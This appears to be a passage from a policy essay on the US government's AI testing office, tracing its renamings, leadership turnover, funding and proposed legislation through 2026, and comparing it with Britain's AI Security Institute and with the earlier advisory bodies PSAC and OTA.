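The US government has had an office for testing advanced AI since November 2023, when the Commerce Department created one at Joe Biden's direction. The department called it the AI Safety Institute and put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has worked on measurement and technical standards for more than 120 years. Congress did not pass a law to establish it.

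The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, started in February 2024. The Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* lists five more leaders the department appointed that April, including Paul Christiano as head of AI safety.

Christiano is the clearest American example of an AI risk expert in a government post. He had run a team at OpenAI working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and founded a nonprofit research centre on the same problem. NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024) describes his job as designing and running tests of the most advanced models, mainly for abilities that could threaten national security. The other four appointees came from universities and government offices.

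In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily agreed to give the U.S. AI Safety Institute access to their major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

### One change of party

Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI when he took office in January 2025, but this did not close the institute. The order had assigned tasks to the Commerce Department, and the department itself had set up the institute, so closing it would have taken a separate decision.

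Kelly left in early February, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Later that month, AI safety advocates objected to reports that the administration was targeting NIST (Meyer, 2025, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*). Christiano stayed, and Transformer's July 2026 analysis, *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, still names him as head of AI safety a year and a half into the new administration.

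In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards" and that the center would keep AI systems secure by national security standards. Carvao (2025), in a Harvard commentary, found this language somewhat contradictory.

People disagreed about how much the new name meant. The Next Web's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* calls the change "more than cosmetic", because dropping "safety" signalled a preference for light rules. According to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". The group seems to have been right about the daily work, since two people familiar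 with the center told Transformer that it had kept testing models as it had under Biden.

### Three heads in 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the center, and dropped him within days. Accounts differ on whether he had started. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) says he was still onboarding when the department picked someone else. Transformer and The Next Web say he was forced out four days into the job. The accounts may differ partly in wording, because new government employees often spend their first days onboarding.

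The department said only that it had decided to move in a different direction. The usual explanation is that Burns had worked for Anthropic. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions, and the defence secretary had declared it a supply chain risk. Transformer attributes the decision partly to this dispute.

Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He resigned on July 20, after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment had always been temporary, although the Commerce Department had introduced him in April as "the next Director" without mentioning a time limit. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, three weeks into the job, became acting head. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by early November.

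The center also lost much of its freedom to publish. On June 2 Trump signed an order on AI and security. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the center to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the Journal's story, names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials.

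The pause was only partial. On July 17 the center released NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a Chinese model that anyone can download. That month the center and its British counterpart also published a joint assessment of another Chinese model. In August Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained in a letter to Lutnick that the center's latest reports on Chinese models left out what it used to publish about propaganda and censorship.

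By October the center had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. The newest item featured on the center's NIST web page was the GLM-5.2 assessment.

Control over the center was moving to the White House at the same time. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays an October 12 report that three unnamed senior officials at the center would start reporting to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the center. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a November 8 Associated Press story carried by ABC News, describes the arrangement as informal and reports that the center has stopped publishing its research.

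Trump has meanwhile set up other bodies for AI policy, including the Super Intelligence Force, a new task force that has no statutory authority either (Stan 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). In September he asked AI companies to police themselves under a voluntary pact, and on December 3 the White House said that six of them had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. These auditors could support the center's work or replace part of it.

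### The British institute

Britain's institute began in much the same way. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up an AI taskforce in 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. Ministers created it inside the department for science and technology, without an act of Parliament. Labour kept the institute after winning the July 2024 election and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Both countries removed "safety" from the name within a few months of each other.

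The British institute is much larger. ABC News reports that the US center's $10 million a year is about an eighth of the British budget, which implies a British budget of about $80 million. Transformer reports that the British institute has almost six times as much money as the American one and more than three times the staff. Its funding comparison counts a loan that raises the American total to about $15 million, which implies just under $90 million for the British institute.

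Jade Leung, one of the institute's first experts, joined from OpenAI in 2023 and was still its chief technology officer in July 2026, while also advising the prime minister on AI. The institute has had some turnover in its leadership, and in September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became interim director.

It also still publishes, and was releasing new findings on leading models in December 2026. AI companies cite its work in their own safety documents. According to Transformer, the documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that the American center did. (The center may have passed on findings that the companies did not credit.)

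The British institute had no statute protecting it when Labour took office, but Labour did not oppose it. Its survival resembles that of Britain's Climate Change Committee in 2010.

Each of the two institutes has survived one change of party. That result is consistent with a true chance of survival anywhere from about 16% to 100%, so it adds almost nothing to the evidence from the older bodies.

### A statute for the US center

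Carpenter and Lewis estimate that an office created by a department head is about twice as likely to end in a given year as one with a statute. A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would give the US center a statute. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored it, and AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists five Republican and two Democratic co-sponsors.

The House science committee approved the bill 29 to 0 on June 25, 2026. As of early August, Modern Action, a site that tracks legislation, listed no later action. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

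The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would give the center less protection than a statute usually does, because the center's legal basis would expire five years after enactment. Supporters would need a new majority in about 2031 to extend it. The statute would still be in force when Trump's term ends in January 2029, which may be when the center is most at risk.

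The bill would also have prevented little of what happened in 2026. The commerce secretary would still choose the director, and the text does not stop him from replacing one after four days. The director "may" publish test results but would not have to. Companies would still decide whether to submit their models. The center would need their consent to publish what they told it, and no government could use that information to regulate them.

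One clause that might make more difference would require the White House to include the director in any interagency process it convenes on AI policy, and would let the director send recommendations directly to the National Security Council. PSAC lost this kind of access in the 1960s.

According to Lawfare, Congress has already used an annual defence bill to give another AI office a basis in law: the AI Security Center at the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence. If the Commerce center closed, the NSA center could take over part of its work, though probably in secret.

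### Ten million dollars a year

The US center received $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That is less than half of OTA's budget in its last year, even before adjusting for three decades of inflation. Transformer counts an extra $5 million for 2026, which is half of a two-year loan from a government technology fund.

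Constant funding under presidents of both parties suggests Congress was willing to keep the center open but not to enlarge it. Obernolte thinks it needs close to $100 million a year. He offered an amendment for that sum in committee but withdrew it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), leaving the bill at $20 million a year. Transformer explains that a House rule stopped the committee from going above that level.

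The $20 million is also only an authorisation, and the appropriations committees could provide less or none, as they did with OTA. Even if they provided all of it, the British institute would have about four times as much.

### The president's confidence, and the case for moving closer

Transformer argues that the administration has sidelined the center, though nobody is trying to close it. Its best evidence is the government's handling of two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. In mid-2026 the Commerce Department, which contains the center, used export controls to block access to both. The center had apparently tested the model days before, and Fall had reportedly received a briefing on what it could do. But the tests seem to have had little effect on the decision, which came out of a contest among people with influence over the president, including the treasury secretary, the White House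 chief of staff and several business leaders.

This episode is evidence against treating appointments as influence. The government had a testing office with well-regarded experts who had examined the product, and their own department formally made the decision, but the people who settled it mostly worked elsewhere.

Other agencies have also taken over some of the center's subjects. The June order told the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for testing the cyber abilities of advanced models. Some officials told the Journal that this duplicated work the center was already doing. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* adds that the White House did not name the center among the agencies involved when it announced a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software weaknesses.

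Some people therefore think the center should be closer to the White House. They argue that this could give it more prominence and perhaps more money, ABC News reports. A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the move. This view has a good precedent, since Eisenhower's scientists had their greatest influence after he brought them into the White House in 1957. The center also has little to lose from being closer to the president if nobody consults it during a crisis.

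The argument against the move is that the center's findings could be changed to suit the president or the AI industry, or never published. Two former officials discussed the new arrangement with the Associated Press only anonymously, to protect people still working there. The staff would answer partly to Cairncross, who helped stop their public reports in June.

Both arguments may be right about different things, as they were for PSAC. The move probably raises the chance that someone reads the work of the center's experts this year, but lowers the chance that the office keeps any independence. It would also tie the experts more closely to two officials who will probably leave when the president does, or earlier.

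### Supporters in Congress and in the industry

The center has broader support in Congress than the campaign to revive OTA has. Brian Babin, the Republican who chairs the science committee, wants to give it more than $20 million a year, and Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have voted for Obernolte's $100 million.

On June 26, a day after the committee's vote, Senator Budd (2026), a Republican, asked Cairncross and Kratsios to let the center keep working and, "to the extent possible", to publish its research. He praised its reports on security problems in Chinese models. Khanna, a Democrat, asked for many of the same things in his letter. So both parties value the center at least partly as a source of information about China. That may protect its work on China more than it protects its tests of American models.

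No vote has yet tested whether this support would hold if it meant giving something up. OTA also had admirers in both parties when Congress closed it.

The industry that the center examines wants it to continue, a kind of support OTA never had. OpenAI called for a stronger center in June, and NIST describes it as the industry's "primary point of contact" in the government. The center cannot regulate, but companies may value it much as they value a familiar regulator, since a federal test could help them argue against stricter rules. That would help the center survive, though perhaps in a form that companies find comfortable.

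### What has survived so far

| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Post | Christiano in place in July 2026; no permanent director since then | Leung in place in July 2026 |
| Body | Open, under its third name | Open, under its second name |
| Function | Testing continues; little published since July 2026 | Testing and publication continue |
| Policy | Biden's order revoked; voluntary testing kept | Voluntary testing kept |

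The American posts have differed as much as those in the earlier cases. Christiano's technical post lasted through the change of president, while the directors changed. Kelly stayed a year and Fall three months, both well short of the average for PSAC's chairmen. Kelly left after a change of party, but Burns and Fall lost or gave up the job under the administration that had chosen them, so counting only departures that followed a change of party would miss both.

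Voluntary testing before release is the policy that survived best. Trump's June order keeps it in a lighter form. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) writes that developers "may—but are not required to—" give the government early access to a model for up to 30 days. An earlier draft reportedly set the period at 90 days.

It is hard to credit Christiano or his colleagues with this policy. Under Biden, before the institute had a leadership team, the leading companies had already promised to share information about their models. The experts may have made the tests good enough for a second administration to want them, which would be an achievement, but nothing on the public record shows that they changed a president's mind.

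### Other comparisons

In arguments about new technology, people mostly mention OTA when they propose reviving it. Andrew Yang, who built his 2020 presidential campaign around automation and AI, promised to bring it back. No president could order a new OTA to stop publishing. But it would have no more right than the present center to examine an unreleased model, and at OTA's old pace, the models it studied would be obsolete before it finished its reports.

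The White House said in November that Trump had commissioned a report on AI risks from PCAST, the modern counterpart of PSAC. Eisenhower and Kennedy made similar requests of their scientists, though Trump can keep the report secret or ignore it.

ABC News uses a different comparison, the federal agency that tests cars. The agency's engineers crash vehicles into walls, the government publishes the results, and the agency then sets safety standards that manufacturers must meet. The article does not discuss PSAC or OTA, but anyone who accepts this comparison should reject them as models, since neither could compel companies to act. On this view, the center's main weakness is its lack of legal power, and whether the president trusts its experts matters less.

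A broader draft bill by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, moves slightly in that direction. According to Transformer, it would have the center license private auditors of AI models and require the leading developers to hire one, though they could ignore the auditor's recommendations. The draft would also override many state AI laws, a provision that put off most Democrats and made the bill unlikely to pass in this Congress.

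### Where the comparison with PSAC and OTA is weak

Most PSAC members worked for universities, and few depended on the makers of the weapons they judged. By contrast, much of the expertise on advanced AI is inside the companies that build it. Christiano, Burns and Leung had all worked at OpenAI. The pool of experts is so small that Christiano sat on the advisory board of the British taskforce in 2023, before joining the American institute.

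Governments also have to compete with these companies for staff. Kratsios told the House science committee in July that it was hard to recruit testers who could easily earn more in the private sector. He wants experts to come for "tours of duty" and then return. The House bill would let the center hire up to 15 people outside the normal pay rules, with salaries no higher than the vice president's. Even if the center survives for decades, few of its experts may stay for more than a few years, and most who leave will probably do so for money or more interesting work. Counting every departure as a sign of political pressure would therefore overstate that pressure.

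Experience at a company can also disqualify an expert. Nixon's people distrusted PSAC's scientists for their public statements, but now having worked at Anthropic can be enough to make an expert suspect. Others besides Burns have faced suspicion over ties to the company. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports criticism of Jason Matheny, a Biden adviser who hired staff with ties to a nonprofit funded by a major investor in Anthropic. Such conflicts of interest deserve scrutiny, because a tester who owns shares in a company or hopes to return there has a reason to go easy on it. But a government that rules out everyone with such ties will have few candidates left who understand the newest models.

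Another difference is that the AI center depends on those it examines more than any of the earlier American bodies did. It sees a new model only if the company agrees, whereas PSAC could study a missile defence because the government was paying for it. A company that disliked the results could withdraw, and the center's work would shrink even if the president and Congress both wanted it to continue.

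AI also changes much faster than the subjects of the earlier cases. PSAC's objection that an enemy could overwhelm a missile defence with extra warheads remained valid for decades. Twenty-two days after GLM-5.2 came out, the center finished its assessment, which found that the model roughly matched the overall abilities of an OpenAI model released six months earlier. Findings like these lose much of their value within a year. The models that Christiano's team tested in 2024 will be more than four years old when the present presidential term ends in January 2029.

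For this reason, the survival of a particular policy may be a poor measure of AI advisers' success. A ban on DDT can still work after fifty years unchanged, but a rule based on a specific level of computing power or a specific test may need replacing within two years. Closing a testing office for one presidential term could also do more damage in AI than in most fields, because its successor would have to rebuild the tests as well as the staff.
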